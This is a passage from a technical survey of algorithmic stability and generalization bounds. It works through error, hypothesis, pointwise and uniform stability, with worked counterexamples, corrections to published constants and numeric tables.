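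The instability in this example fades as n grows, since p approaches 1/2. At n = 10,000 the average move is only 0.004. A different construction shows that the theorem can be far from right even for large samples. Let every label be 1. For an odd number of examples, the algorithm computes the fractional part of the sum of the inputs. If it is below 1/2, the algorithm predicts 1 everywhere and has risk 0. Otherwise it predicts 0 everywhere and has risk 1. For an even number of examples, it returns a fixed model with risk 1/2. When n is even, every deletion therefore changes the risk by 1/2. Yet the outcomes of the n leave-one-out tests are pairwise independent fair coin flips, so their average estimates the risk with a root-mean-square error of 1/(2√n). At n = 10,000 that is 0.005, the same as for a test set of 10,000 fresh examples. According to the theorem, the chance of an error of 0.1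 or more would be at least 15 per cent, but by Chebyshev's inequality it is at most 0.25 per cent.

A weaker claim is true, namely that error stability in Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári's sense is necessary for the leave-one-out estimate to be accurate on average. The mean of the leave-one-out error is the expected risk after n − 1 examples, so the estimate can be accurate on average only if that risk is close to the expected risk after n. The abstract of the 1999 journal version by Kearns and Ron states only that "some form of error stability" is necessary, which is correct on this reading. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) gives a further necessary condition for algorithms whose risk varies little from sample to sample. The mean squared difference between the average risk of the n leave-one-out models and the risk of the full-sample model must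 be small.

Error stability is not sufficient either, and Kearns and Ron's proof of this is correct. In the counterexample, an even number of inputs lie on a circle, all with label 0, and each model predicts 1 on one half of the circle and 0 on the other. Every model has risk 1/2, so the error-stability constant is 0 in all three versions. The VC dimension is 2. The algorithm numbers the inputs, adds up the numbers in its sample and uses the total to decide how far to rotate the half-circle. When an input is deleted, the new model's prediction on it depends only on the total for the full sample, so all n leave-one-out tests give the same result. The leave-one-out error is therefore 1 on half of the samples and 0 on the other half, and it always differs from the risk by 1/2. The algorithm violates the third assumption of the sanity-check theorem, because on half of the samples its leave-one-out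 error of 0 is below its training error.

### A learner that memorizes

In the circle example, the training error estimates the risk well because the class is so simple. With richer classes, error stability does not guarantee this either. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (Kutin and Niyogi, 2002) gives an example in which error stability is nearly perfect but the training error is useless as an estimate of the risk.

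The inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and a share η of them have the label −1, the rest 1. For a new input, the learner copies the label of the nearest training input if it lies within a distance w, and otherwise answers 1. Kutin and Niyogi let w shrink faster than 1/n. This example uses w = 1/n².

Replacing one training example can change the learner's predictions only within w of the old or new input. These two intervals have total length at most 4w, so the risk changes by at most 4/n². This holds for every sample, so the learner satisfies even Bousquet and Elisseeff's version of error stability, with a constant that falls faster than the 1/n they require of a stable algorithm.

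The training error is 0, as for the nearest-neighbour rule.

The learner can answer −1 only within w of a training input labeled −1. These stretches cover at most 2nw = 2/n of the interval. Everywhere else it answers 1, which is wrong whenever the label is −1. Its risk is therefore at least η − 2/n, and so is its generalization gap.

With η = 0.3, the numbers are:

| n | Largest change in risk | Training error | Generalization gap |
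|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | at most 0.0004 | 0 | at least 0.28 |
| 10,000 | at most 0.00000004 | 0 | at least 0.2998 |

Setting w = 0 gives pure memorization. The error-stability constant is then exactly 0 and the gap exactly η, at every sample size.

Each training example changes the learner's predictions only in a tiny neighbourhood of that example. The neighbourhood is too small to affect the risk, but it contains the example itself, where the training error is evaluated. On-average stability captures this change. When an example with the label −1 enters the sample, the loss on it almost always falls from 1 to 0, so the on-average constant and the leave-one-out error are both close to η.

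### How far the risk varies between samples

If error stability is defined by the change in risk for each sample individually, a small stability constant keeps the risk close to its mean. An unlucky sample then leads to a risk only slightly higher than a typical sample does.

The derivation uses an inequality due to Steele, which Bousquet and Elisseeff quote. For any function F of the sample,

Var(F(S)) ≤ ½ Σᵢ E[(F(S) − F(S⁽ⁱ⁾))²].

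Suppose replacing one example never changes the risk by more than γ. The variance of the risk is then at most nγ²/2. With γ = 1/n and n = 10,000, the standard deviation is at most about 0.007. McDiarmid's inequality, which requires the same worst-case condition, bounds the probability that the risk differs from its mean by ε or more by 2exp(−2ε²/(nγ²)). For ε = 0.02, this bound is about 1 in 1,500.

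If γ falls only like 1/√n, the variance bound stays at 1/2, which is useless for losses between 0 and 1. The error stability that Kearns and Ron derive for ERM falls no faster than √(d/n), so it doesn't give a useful variance bound either. The risk of ERM over such a class still stays close to its mean because of uniform convergence.

Under the high-probability definition, if replacing one example changes the risk by more than β₂ with probability at most β₁, the variance of the risk is at most (n/2)(β₂² + β₁M²). Rare jumps contribute the β₁M² term, so the bound is small only if β₁ is much smaller than 1/n. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári's definition does not bound the variance at all. An algorithm that applied the fractional-part rule at every sample size would always have an expected risk of 1/2, and so a stability constant of 0, but its actual risk would be 0 on half of the samples and 1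 on the other half.

For the memorizing learner with η = 0.3 and n = 10,000, the standard deviation of the risk is below 0.000003. Its risk is about 0.3 on practically every sample, but its training error is always 0. Kutin and Niyogi split the problem of bounding the gap into three conditions: the risk must stay near its mean, the training error must stay near its mean, and the two means must be close. Error stability can ensure the first. The memorizing learner also meets the second, since its training error never varies, but it fails the third, which on-average stability measures.

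## What do hypothesis stability and its pointwise form guarantee?

Error stability compares two models only by their overall risk, so it misses changes at individual examples. Hypothesis stability compares their losses at one example at a time and averages the absolute differences. In the notation of Bousquet and Elisseeff (Definition 3), slightly adapted, an algorithm has hypothesis stability β_hyp if, for every position i,

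E|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), z)| ≤ β_hyp,

where z is a fresh example. By their Definition 4, it has pointwise hypothesis stability β_pt if, for every i,

E|ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), zᵢ)| ≤ β_pt.

The two definitions differ only in the test point. The fresh example z is in neither training sample, while zᵢ is in the first but not the second.

For binary classifiers, deleting one training example changes the loss at z by 1 if it changes the prediction there and by 0 otherwise, so the hypothesis stability parameter β_hyp bounds the expected share of inputs whose prediction changes.

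The memorizing learner of the previous section shows how much the choice of test point matters. In the learner's pure form, deleting an example changes the prediction only at that example's input. If the inputs are continuous, a fresh input almost surely differs from the deleted one, so the hypothesis-stability constant is 0. At the deleted example, the loss rises from 0 to 1 whenever the label is −1, so the pointwise constant is η, the share of labels that are −1. The generalization gap is also η.

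The leave-one-out error of this learner, by contrast, is close to its risk. Hypothesis stability connects the risk to the leave-one-out error, and the pointwise form connects the leave-one-out error to the training error, so connecting the training error to the risk requires both.

The training error R̂ and the leave-one-out error R̂_loo both average the loss over the same n examples. Their difference is therefore the average of n changes in loss, so pointwise hypothesis stability directly gives E|R̂_loo − R̂| ≤ β_pt. The bound from hypothesis stability is harder to prove because the n leave-one-out tests depend on each other.

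### From hypothesis stability to the leave-one-out error

The proof bounds the expected squared difference between the risk and the leave-one-out error. When one expands the square (R − R̂_loo)², every term is an expected product of two losses. The terms in which the same training example appears twice add at most M²/(2n). The others involve two training examples, a and b, and two fresh ones, c and d. Let T be the remaining n − 2 training examples, and let f(ab; c) be the loss at c of the model trained on T, a and b. If the test point is a or b itself, the algorithm trains without it, as the leave-one-out error requires. What is left to bound is

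E[f(ab; c)f(ab; d) − 2f(ab; c)f(ab; a) + f(ab; a)f(ab; b)].

All four points are independent draws from one distribution, so renaming them changes no expectation. The expression therefore equals the expected sum of three products:

- [f(ab; c) − f(cb; c)] · [f(ab; d) − f(ac; b)]
- [f(cb; c) − f(bd; c)] · [f(ab; d) − f(bc; d)]
- [f(ab; d) − f(bd; d)] · [f(bd; c) − f(bd; b)]

Multiplying out gives twelve terms, eight of which cancel in pairs after renaming. In each product, the first bracket compares two models whose training samples differ by one deletion, at a point outside both samples. In the top line, for example, f(ab; c) uses T, a and b, while f(cb; c) uses only T and b. The expected absolute value of the first bracket is thus at most β_hyp. The second bracket never exceeds M in absolute value. Adding the three products gives part of Lemma 9 of Bousquet and Elisseeff:

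E[(R − R̂_loo)²] ≤ M²/(2n) + 3Mβ_hyp.

Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a statement about a single sample. For any random variable X, the probability that |X| reaches ε is at most E[X²]/ε². Setting that ratio equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R − R̂_loo| ≤ √((M² + 6Mnβ_hyp)/(2nδ)).

This is the leave-one-out half of their Theorem 11, and its constants are correct. The printed proof cites an inequality that would give 6Mβ_hyp in the second moment, but another inequality in the same lemma gives the required 3Mβ_hyp. Kearns and Ron quote an equivalent bound for classifiers, which they credit to Devroye and Wagner. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) and *Stacking and Stability* (Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev, 2019) restate the Theorem 11 bound with the same constants. Rakhlin and colleagues give a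 simpler proof, but it roughly doubles both terms of the second moment.

The renaming step assumes that the order of the examples does not matter. Elisseeff and colleagues also treat algorithms for which the order matters. Both terms of their second-moment bound are then four times as large, so the final bound doubles. They need this case for randomized algorithms because, when the random choices are fixed, such as which positions in the sample to use, swapping two examples can change the model.

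When some model in the class makes no errors, ERM has hypothesis stability, and Kearns and Ron calculate how stable it is. Let the class have VC dimension d. With high probability, the models trained with and without one example each disagree with the correct classifier on a share of inputs of order at most (d/n)ln(n/d), so they disagree with each other on at most the sum of the two shares. The leave-one-out error is therefore within order √((d/n)ln(n/d)/δ) of the risk.

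### The correction to the training-error bound

The same algebra works for the training error if the algorithm no longer drops the test point from its sample. The first bracket in each product then compares a model trained on an example with one trained on a replacement, and tests both at the original example. Write γ_pt for a bound on this change, E|ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ)|. Then

E[(R − R̂)²] ≤ M²/(2n) + 3Mγ_pt.

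Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted a bound in terms of removal instead. The training-error half of Theorem 11 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √((M² + 12Mnβ_pt)/(2nδ)).

To prove it, they go from S to S⁽ⁱ⁾ in two steps, first deleting zᵢ and then adding its replacement, and allow β_pt for each. The first step is a removal tested at the removed example, so β_pt is right. The second compares the models trained on S⁻ⁱ and S⁽ⁱ⁾ at zᵢ, which is in neither sample. For that comparison zᵢ is a fresh example, and the correct allowance is β_hyp. Hence γ_pt ≤ β_pt + β_hyp, and the bound should be

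R ≤ R̂ + √((M² + 6Mn(β_hyp + β_pt))/(2nδ)).

If the two constants are equal, this is the same number as before. The theorem is false without β_hyp. A counterexample is an algorithm that acts as the memorizer when n is even and as the contrary learner when n is odd. The memorizer is right only on its training inputs, and the contrary learner is wrong only on them.

For even n, the full model is right at zᵢ because it memorized that example. The model trained without zᵢ is a contrary learner, so it is also right at zᵢ. For odd n, both models are wrong there. Deleting an example therefore never changes the loss at that example, and β_pt = 0 at every sample size. Yet at n = 1,000, the training error is 0 and the risk is 1 on practically every sample. The printed theorem bounds the gap between them by 0.1 with 95 per cent probability, so it fails here. The corrected bound holds because a deletion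 changes the loss at every fresh point, which makes β_hyp = 1.

Elisseeff and colleagues report the mistake in a footnote and credit Poggio and co-authors with finding it. They fix it by switching to a replace-one definition, in which pointwise hypothesis stability compares two models trained on samples of equal size. The constant is then γ_pt, and no separate condition on fresh examples is needed. Their 2005 paper keeps the factor 12 from the original theorem, although the lemma gives 6 under the new definition. Arsov and colleagues also use the replace-one definition.

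One can also keep the removal definition and add other conditions. Devroye and Wagner's older method, which Bousquet and Elisseeff describe, goes through the leave-one-out error:

E[(R − R̂)²] ≤ 2E[(R − R̂_loo)²] + 2Mβ_pt ≤ M²/n + 6Mβ_hyp + 2Mβ_pt.

The coefficient of β_pt is 2 in this older bound and 3 in Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem once it is corrected to include β_hyp. The older bound is therefore better when β_pt is much larger than β_hyp, so their claim that the older method gives worse constants is only partly true.

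Rakhlin and colleagues combine the removal form with limits on how much the risk and the training error change when one example is deleted. The limit on the risk alone excludes the alternating learner, whose risk jumps between 0 and 1. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári's bound uses both the fresh-point and removed-point constants, because they found that the fresh-point constant alone cannot control the training error.

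### What the bounds give in numbers

Let n = 1,000 and M = 1, and suppose every stability constant is 1/n. The results are:

| Bound | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Training error, 2002 formula | 0.36 | 2.55 |
| Training error, corrected, removal constants | 0.36 | 2.55 |
| Training error, replace-one constant with factor 6 | 0.26 | 1.87 |
| Leave-one-out error | 0.26 | 1.87 |

The bounds in the last column are all above 1, so they give no information. At δ = 0.001, the bound from the 2002 formula falls below 1 only with more than 6,500 examples, and reaches 0.1 only with 650,000.

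These bounds grow like 1/√δ as the failure probability δ shrinks. Reducing δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent multiplies every bound by √50, or about 7. This is still better than Kearns and Ron's sanity-check bound, which grows like 1/δ, but much worse than the bound from uniform stability, which grows like √ln(1/δ).

The same factor loosens the bound when several algorithms are compared. To get a bound that holds for Q algorithms at once, one can allow each a failure probability of δ/Q, which multiplies the bound by √Q. Elisseeff and colleagues point out that this is a reason to want a stronger definition. In the example above, comparing 20 algorithms raises the leave-one-out bound at δ = 0.05 from 0.26 to 1.18.

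A sharper inequality than Chebyshev's would not solve this, because these definitions allow rare, very large gaps between training error and risk. Let the inputs be uniform on [0, 1] and every label 1, and let a learner predict 0 on all inputs outside its sample. On its training inputs it predicts 1 if their average falls in a range that has probability 1/1,000, and 0 otherwise. Deleting an example never changes the prediction on a fresh input, so β_hyp = 0. At the deleted example, the loss changes only when the average is in the range, so β_pt = γ_pt = 1/1,000. When the average is in the range, the training error is 0 and the risk is 1.

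With n = 1,000 and stability constants no larger than 1/n, the gap can be 1 with probability 1/1,000. No bound that uses only these constants can therefore be below 1 for a failure probability below 1/1,000. To exclude such cases, a definition has to limit rare large changes as well as the average change, for example by bounding higher moments.

The majority rule on fair coin flips shows the same thing for the leave-one-out error. At n = 10,000, its leave-one-out error differs from its true error by 1/2 on the 0.8 per cent of samples that are evenly split. Deleting a label changes the rule's prediction only when the sample is evenly split and the tie-break favours the deleted label, so β_hyp is about 0.4 per cent. With ln(1/δ) in place of 1/δ, the bound at δ = 0.8 per cent would be about 0.24, which is less than the actual difference of 1/2.

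### Nearest-neighbour rules

The k-nearest-neighbour rule predicts the majority label among the k training inputs closest to a new input. Its hypothesis stability has a bound that holds for any distribution. Deleting zᵢ can change the prediction at a new input only if zᵢ is one of that input's k nearest neighbours. Ignoring ties in distance, each of the n training examples is equally likely, by symmetry, to be among these k neighbours. So zᵢ is among them with probability k/n, and therefore β_hyp ≤ k/n.

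The VC bound gives no guarantee for k-nearest-neighbor rules because their VC dimension is infinite. A different complexity measure would not help, because uniform convergence would require the training error to be accurate, and with k = 1 and coin-flip labels it is off by 1/2 at every n. Stability is useful here because it can guarantee that the leave-one-out error is accurate even when the training error is not.

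The k/n bound is pessimistic for large k, since losing one neighbour rarely changes the vote. When a neighbour is removed, the next nearest example takes its place. If k is odd, the majority changes only if the other k − 1 votes are tied and the old and new labels differ. For coin-flip labels, the probability of a tie is about √(2/(πk)), and the labels differ half the time. Multiplying both probabilities by k/n gives a hypothesis-stability constant of about (1/n)√(k/(2π)). Devroye and Wagner proved a bound of (4/n)√(k/(2π)), which Bousquet and Elisseeff quote without its technical proof. This bound is four times the coin-flip value and also grows like √k, so it is smaller than k/n when k ≥ 3.

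The table gives the leave-one-out bounds for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, along with the pointwise constant for coin-flip labels.

| k | Leave-one-out bound from k/n | Leave-one-out bound from Devroye and Wagner | Pointwise constant on coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 1.23 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 99 | 2.44 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

The pointwise constant does not depend on n. However large the sample, a training example is its own nearest neighbour, so it votes on its own label. Deleting it matters when the other k − 1 votes are tied, and then it can only turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. These changes all go in the same direction, so the pointwise constant equals the expected gap. With k = 9, the training error is about 0.14 too low on average when the labels are coin flips. The training error becomes accurate only if k grows with n.

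The two constants thus move in opposite directions as k grows. A larger k gives each example less weight in the vote on its own label, which improves the training-error bound, but it worsens the leave-one-out bound. Bousquet and Elisseeff find the worse leave-one-out bound counterintuitive, since a vote among many neighbours should be more robust to noise. They note that Devroye and Wagner also proved an exponential bound on the leave-one-out error of these rules that does not depend on k, so the worsening with k comes at least partly from the second-moment method.

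Bagging does not improve the k/n stability bound for k-nearest neighbours either. It trains the rule on many random resamples of the data and averages the results. On a resample with j distinct examples, the bound is k/j, but a given example appears in that resample with probability j/n. The product is k/n, up to a factor of 2 that arises because Elisseeff and colleagues use a different loss for the averaged output. They note that this agrees with experiments by Leo Breiman, the inventor of bagging, who found that it did not help nearest-neighbour rules.

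## What does uniform stability demand and guarantee?

Hypothesis stability limits only the average change in loss, so it allows rare samples on which the training error is badly wrong. Uniform stability allows no exceptions. In Bousquet and Elisseeff's Definition 6, an algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every sample S of size n, every position i and every test point z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), z)| ≤ β.

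Most later papers use replacement instead, among them Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. Their condition is that, for every sample, every position, every replacement example and every test point,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)| ≤ γ.

Replacing an example is the same as deleting it and adding another, so γ ≤ 2β. The factor 2 is sometimes needed. Suppose every example is +1 or −1, and the loss at every test point is 1/2 plus a small number c times the sum of the examples. Deleting an example changes the loss by c, but replacing +1 with −1 changes it by 2c. For other algorithms the two constants are equal. For example, if the algorithm returns the average of n numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is the distance from that average to the test number, both constants are 1/n.

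Neither form depends on the data distribution, so one can derive the constant from the algorithm and the loss alone, and it holds for any data. But samples that practically never occur count as much as typical ones. For example, when labels are 1 with probability 0.6, the majority rule has a uniform-stability constant of 1 even at n = 1,001, where deleting one example almost never changes its prediction. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári add that one can estimate the constant for hypothesis stability from a finite sample, but not the constant for uniform stability.

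Because uniform stability is a worst-case condition, it also holds for examples chosen by an adversary. Replacing k examples changes the loss at any point by at most kγ. Dagan and Feldman note in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions* (2019) that this gives some protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to change a particular prediction.

### The expected gap

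By the renaming identity, the expected gap is an average of changes in loss under replacement, so

|E[R(S) − R̂(S)]| ≤ γ ≤ 2β.

Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, calls this guarantee simple and sharp. A model that mildly memorizes its sample attains it. If the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the model has loss 0 on inputs in its sample and γ on all others, then changing one example changes the loss at any point by at most γ, and the gap between expected and training loss is γ on practically every sample.

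The bound of 2β on the expected gap can often be halved. The expected gap equals the change in expected risk when the sample grows from n − 1 to n examples, plus the expected drop in loss at a point when that point joins the sample. The second term is at most β. If an extra example does not raise the expected risk, the first term is at most zero, so the expected gap is at most β.

### McDiarmid's inequality

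A small expected gap can hide large gaps of opposite sign, so the next step is to show that the gap stays close to its mean. Bousquet and Elisseeff use an inequality that Colin McDiarmid published in 1989. Let F be a function of n independent random variables, and suppose that replacing the i-th one, whatever the values of the others, never changes F by more than cᵢ. Then

P(F − E[F] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²/Σᵢ cᵢ²).

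To prove it, we reveal the variables one at a time and update the expected value of F after each. Given everything revealed before it, the i-th update has mean 0 and lies in an interval of width at most cᵢ. For such an update V, Hoeffding's lemma gives E[exp(λV)] ≤ exp(λ²cᵢ²/8) for any λ. Combining the n updates and applying Markov's inequality to exp(λ(F − E[F])) bounds the probability by exp(λ²Σcᵢ²/8 − λε). The best choice, λ = 4ε/Σcᵢ², gives the result.

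If F is the training error of a fixed model, each cᵢ is M/n and the bound becomes exp(−2nε²/M²), which is Hoeffding's inequality. McDiarmid's inequality also applies to functions that are not sums of independent terms, such as the gap of a learned model.

### The 2002 bound

How far can replacing one example move the gap R(S) − R̂(S)? The risk is an average of losses at fresh points, each of which moves by at most 2β, so the risk moves by at most 2β. The training error has n terms. In n − 1 of them the test point stays the same and only the model changes, which contributes at most 2β in total. In the remaining term both the model and the test point change, so that loss can move by as much as M, but it has weight 1/n. The gap therefore moves by at most

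2β + 2β + M/n = 4β + M/n.

(Going through a deletion and an addition would count M/n twice. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by comparing the two samples directly.)

With every cᵢ equal to 4β + M/n, McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that the gap exceeds its mean by ε or more by exp(−2nε²/(4nβ + M)²). The mean is at most 2β. Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives Bousquet and Elisseeff's Theorem 12. With probability at least 1 − δ,

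R ≤ R̂ + 2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Applying the same argument to the negative of the gap gives a two-sided bound, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

The theorem also covers the leave-one-out error, with β instead of 2β as the first term. The printed proof of this bound mistakenly uses the stability constant for n examples as an upper bound on the constant for n − 1, which is normally larger. The mistake doesn't affect the result when β is proportional to 1/n, because only n − 1 of the n leave-one-out models change when one example changes, and this exactly offsets the larger constant.

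If γ is known directly, the bound can use it instead of 2β. Replacing one example then changes the gap by at most 2γ + M/n, as Feldman and Vondrak observe, and the bound is R̂ + γ + (2nγ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For the averaging algorithm, where β and γ are both 1/n, using γ halves the stability terms in the bound.

The table compares these bounds for n = 1,000 and M = 1. The last row gives the corrected bound from hypothesis stability and its pointwise form.

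| Assumption | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model (Hoeffding) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Uniform stability, γ = 1/n | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Uniform stability, β = 1/n | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Hypothesis and pointwise stability, both 1/n | 0.36 | 2.55 | 80.6 |

At 95 per cent confidence, uniform stability tightens the bound by less than a factor of 2, but the gain grows quickly as the confidence increases. The bound also loosens only slowly as more algorithms are compared. For β = 1/n and δ = 0.05, it rises from 0.20 for one algorithm to 0.28 for 20.

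### When the constant shrinks more slowly

If β = 1/√n, the expected gap is at most 2/√n, which is 0.06 for 1,000 examples and 0.002 for a million. In the high-probability bound, however, 4nβ equals 4√n, and the √n cancels with the one in the denominator. This leaves a term of 4√(ln(1/δ)/2), or about 4.9 at δ = 0.05, for every sample size. Since no gap can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative. At this confidence level, it is informative only if β is below about 0.2/√n, and it tends to 0 only if β falls faster than 1/√n.

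Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen separate the two sources of error. For each test point, they average the loss over all samples the algorithm might have received. This average does not depend on the actual sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and gives the term with M, the sampling error. The rest of the gap is the stability error, for which the 2002 bound exceeds the bound on the mean by a factor of order √n. Under McDiarmid's inequality, the effects of the n examples can add up like n independent errors of size 4β, whose sum is typically of order β√n.

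When β is of order 1/n, β√n is of order 1/√n, which is no larger than the sampling error that even a fixed model has, so Bousquet and Elisseeff describe their theorem as tight in that case. But Feldman and Vondrak point out that regularized learning and gradient descent on convex problems reach their best expected error only with γ of order 1/√n, where the bound fails. The failure comes from the proof method rather than from uniform stability, since *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) reduces the stability error to order γ ln(1/δ).

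### Where the definition fails

Under the 0-1 loss, a change in loss is either 0 or 1, so a uniform stability constant below 1 means that replacing an example never changes any prediction. Because n replacements can turn any sample into any other, an algorithm with such a constant must return the same classifier whatever the data. Every classification algorithm that learns from its data therefore has the constant 1, including the k-nearest-neighbour rules, whose hypothesis stability is at most k/n.

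Kutin and Niyogi show that even with other losses, the uniform stability constant of ERM over a finite class does not go to zero as n grows. If we start from a sample on which ERM returns one model and replace examples one at a time until it returns another, some single replacement must change the model. The loss can then change by as much as the two models' losses differ at any point. The constant is therefore at least the smallest such maximum difference over all pairs of models in the class, which does not depend on n.

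For example, let the data be numbers between 0 and 1, let the loss be the distance to the test number, and let ERM choose between the predictions 0.4 and 0.6. Their losses differ by 0.2 at the test number 0, so the uniform-stability constant is at least 0.2 at every sample size, and the 2002 bound is useless. The training error is still a good estimate of the risk, because there are only two models. Hoeffding's inequality applied to each shows that with 1,000 examples the gap is at most 0.043 with 95 per cent probability.

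ERM can be uniformly stable. For example, the average of n numbers in [0, 1] is the ERM for squared distance, and replacing one number changes its loss by at most 2/n. ERM loses uniform stability when replacing one example can make it jump from one model to a distant one, but the average moves smoothly. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that a uniformly stable algorithm must depart significantly from ERM and accept some training errors, which is too strong as a general rule. They reason that the training error and leave-one-out error of such an algorithm can differ by at most β on any sample, whereas ERM usually fits its own examples much better than the ones left out.

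Unbounded losses cause a different problem. If the numbers in the averaging example can be arbitrarily large, replacing one can move the average arbitrarily far, so no finite γ exists. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári identify the same problem in ridge regression, a regularized form of least squares, when the responses are unbounded. Even with a finite γ, McDiarmid's inequality would give no useful bound if M were infinite.

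The averages of normally distributed numbers still stay close to their mean, because huge values are rare. A bound that uses this fact has to take the distribution into account. *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability* (Kontorovich, 2013) replaces the largest possible distance between two examples with a "subgaussian diameter", which measures how quickly large distances become improbable. For the standard normal distribution, the largest distance is infinite, but the subgaussian diameter is √2. The average of 1,000 such numbers then differs from its mean by more than 0.2 with a probability of at most about 1 in 11,000. The bound's exponent is four times smaller than McDiarmid's for the same diameter, and its stability condition requires the change in loss to be at most β times the distance between the old and new examples.

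### Margins for classification

Bousquet and Elisseeff's fix for classification relies on the real number f(x) that many classifiers compute before predicting its sign as the label. With labels y of −1 and 1, deleting an example that moves f(x) from 0.001 to −0.001 changes the predicted label but hardly changes f(x). They define an algorithm as having classification stability β if deleting any one example changes f(x) by at most β at every input x.

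They then replace the 0-1 loss with a ramp. Choose a margin ρ > 0. (They write γ, which here stands for the replacement constant.) The loss ℓ_ρ is

- 1 if yf(x) ≤ 0, so that the sign is wrong or the output is 0
- 1 − yf(x)/ρ if yf(x) is between 0 and ρ
- 0 if yf(x) ≥ ρ.

Under the ramp loss ℓ_ρ, a correct prediction with an output near 0 counts as a partial error. The slope of the loss is at most 1/ρ in absolute value, so changing the output by at most β changes the loss by at most β/ρ. The algorithm therefore has uniform stability β/ρ with respect to ℓ_ρ.

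The ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so the ordinary error rate R is at most the risk under ℓ_ρ. Applying the 2002 bound to ℓ_ρ with M = 1 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂_ρ + 2β/ρ + (4nβ/ρ + 1)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where R̂_ρ is the average ramp loss on the training examples. The sign classifier itself remains unstable under the 0-1 loss. The theorem gets round this by comparing its error rate with a stricter training error.

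A smaller margin ρ lowers R̂_ρ but raises the stability constant. With n = 1,000, β = 1/n and δ = 0.05, the terms added to R̂_ρ total 0.20 for ρ = 1, 0.35 for ρ = 0.5 and 1.61 for ρ = 0.1. Doubling all of an algorithm's outputs does not avoid this trade-off, because it also doubles β.

The bound also requires a margin fixed before seeing the data. To allow any ρ up to some B, Bousquet and Elisseeff apply the bound to the margins B/e, B/e², B/e³ and so on. The k-th margin gets a share of the failure probability proportional to 1/k². Every margin up to B is within a factor e of one on the list. In the resulting bound, eβ replaces β, and √ln(1/δ) gains an extra term √(2 ln ln(eB/ρ)). The shares in their proof add up to as much as 2δ, so the printed ln(1/δ) should be ln(2/δ). In the example with B = ρ = 1, allowing any margin up to B raises the added terms from 0.20 to 0.52.

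Real-valued outputs can help a lot, as the vote of a k-nearest-neighbour rule shows. Let the output be the share of neighbours with label 1 minus the share with label −1. Deleting a training example changes at most one of the k neighbours, so the output changes by at most 2/k. Bousquet and Elisseeff give the real-valued rule only a trivial constant under the absolute loss, which is right for k = 1 but too pessimistic for large k. However, 2/k shrinks only if k grows with n, and the 2002 bound tends to 0 only if k grows faster than √n.

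### Random predictions

Randomizing a classifier's predictions can also make it uniformly stable. If replacing one training example changes the probability of each label at each input by at most γ, the expected 0-1 loss at any point changes by at most γ. The expectation is over the algorithm's random choices, so the bounds above apply to the expected error rate.

Dagan and Feldman show that this works for every class of finite VC dimension d. Their algorithm first draws a random subset containing about a fraction γ of the training data and lists the different ways the class can label it. It keeps one classifier for each labelling, then picks one of these at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the classifier's number of errors on the full sample. One training example has little influence on either step, because it is rarely in the subset and it changes each classifier's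 error count by at most 1, which barely alters the selection probabilities.

The algorithm needs on the order of d/(αγ) + d/α² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within α of the best error rate in the class. The older method of averaging models trained on separate parts of the data needs about d/(α²γ). With d = 10 and α = γ = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs 2,000 examples and the older method needs 10,000.

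When γ = α, the sample size needed is of the same order, up to logarithms, as for learning without a stability requirement. The stability constant is then of order √(d/n), which is too large for the 2002 bound to be informative.

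## How tight can a high-probability bound from uniform stability be?

The stability error in the 2002 bound is of order γ√(n ln(1/δ)), so the bound is useless at γ = 1/√n. Between 2018 and 2026, theorists reduced this term to γ ln(1/δ) and proved that uniform stability alone cannot guarantee a smaller term, up to constant factors. The bound's other term, the sampling error of order M√(ln(1/δ)/n), needed no improvement because even a fixed model has this error.

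### From √n to log n

In 2018 Feldman and Vondrak lowered the stability error to order √(Mγ ln(1/δ)), using a technique from differential privacy. They showed that large gaps are rare by bounding the expected largest gap among many independent samples. A randomized rule that favours large gaps without always choosing the largest is itself stable, so the sample it picks has a small expected gap.

Feldman and Vondrák (2019) gave a shorter proof of the same bound in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*. Divide the training sample into blocks of k examples. The algorithm is still γ-stable as a function of one block when all other examples are held fixed. McDiarmid's inequality therefore bounds the difference between the risk and the average loss on that block by order γ√k + M/√k. The gap for the whole sample is the average of these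 differences, so it has the same bound. The sum γ√k + M/√k is smallest at k = M/γ, where it equals 2√(Mγ). With n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and M = 1, the best block size is 100, and the sum falls from 1.01 when the whole sample is one block to 0.2.

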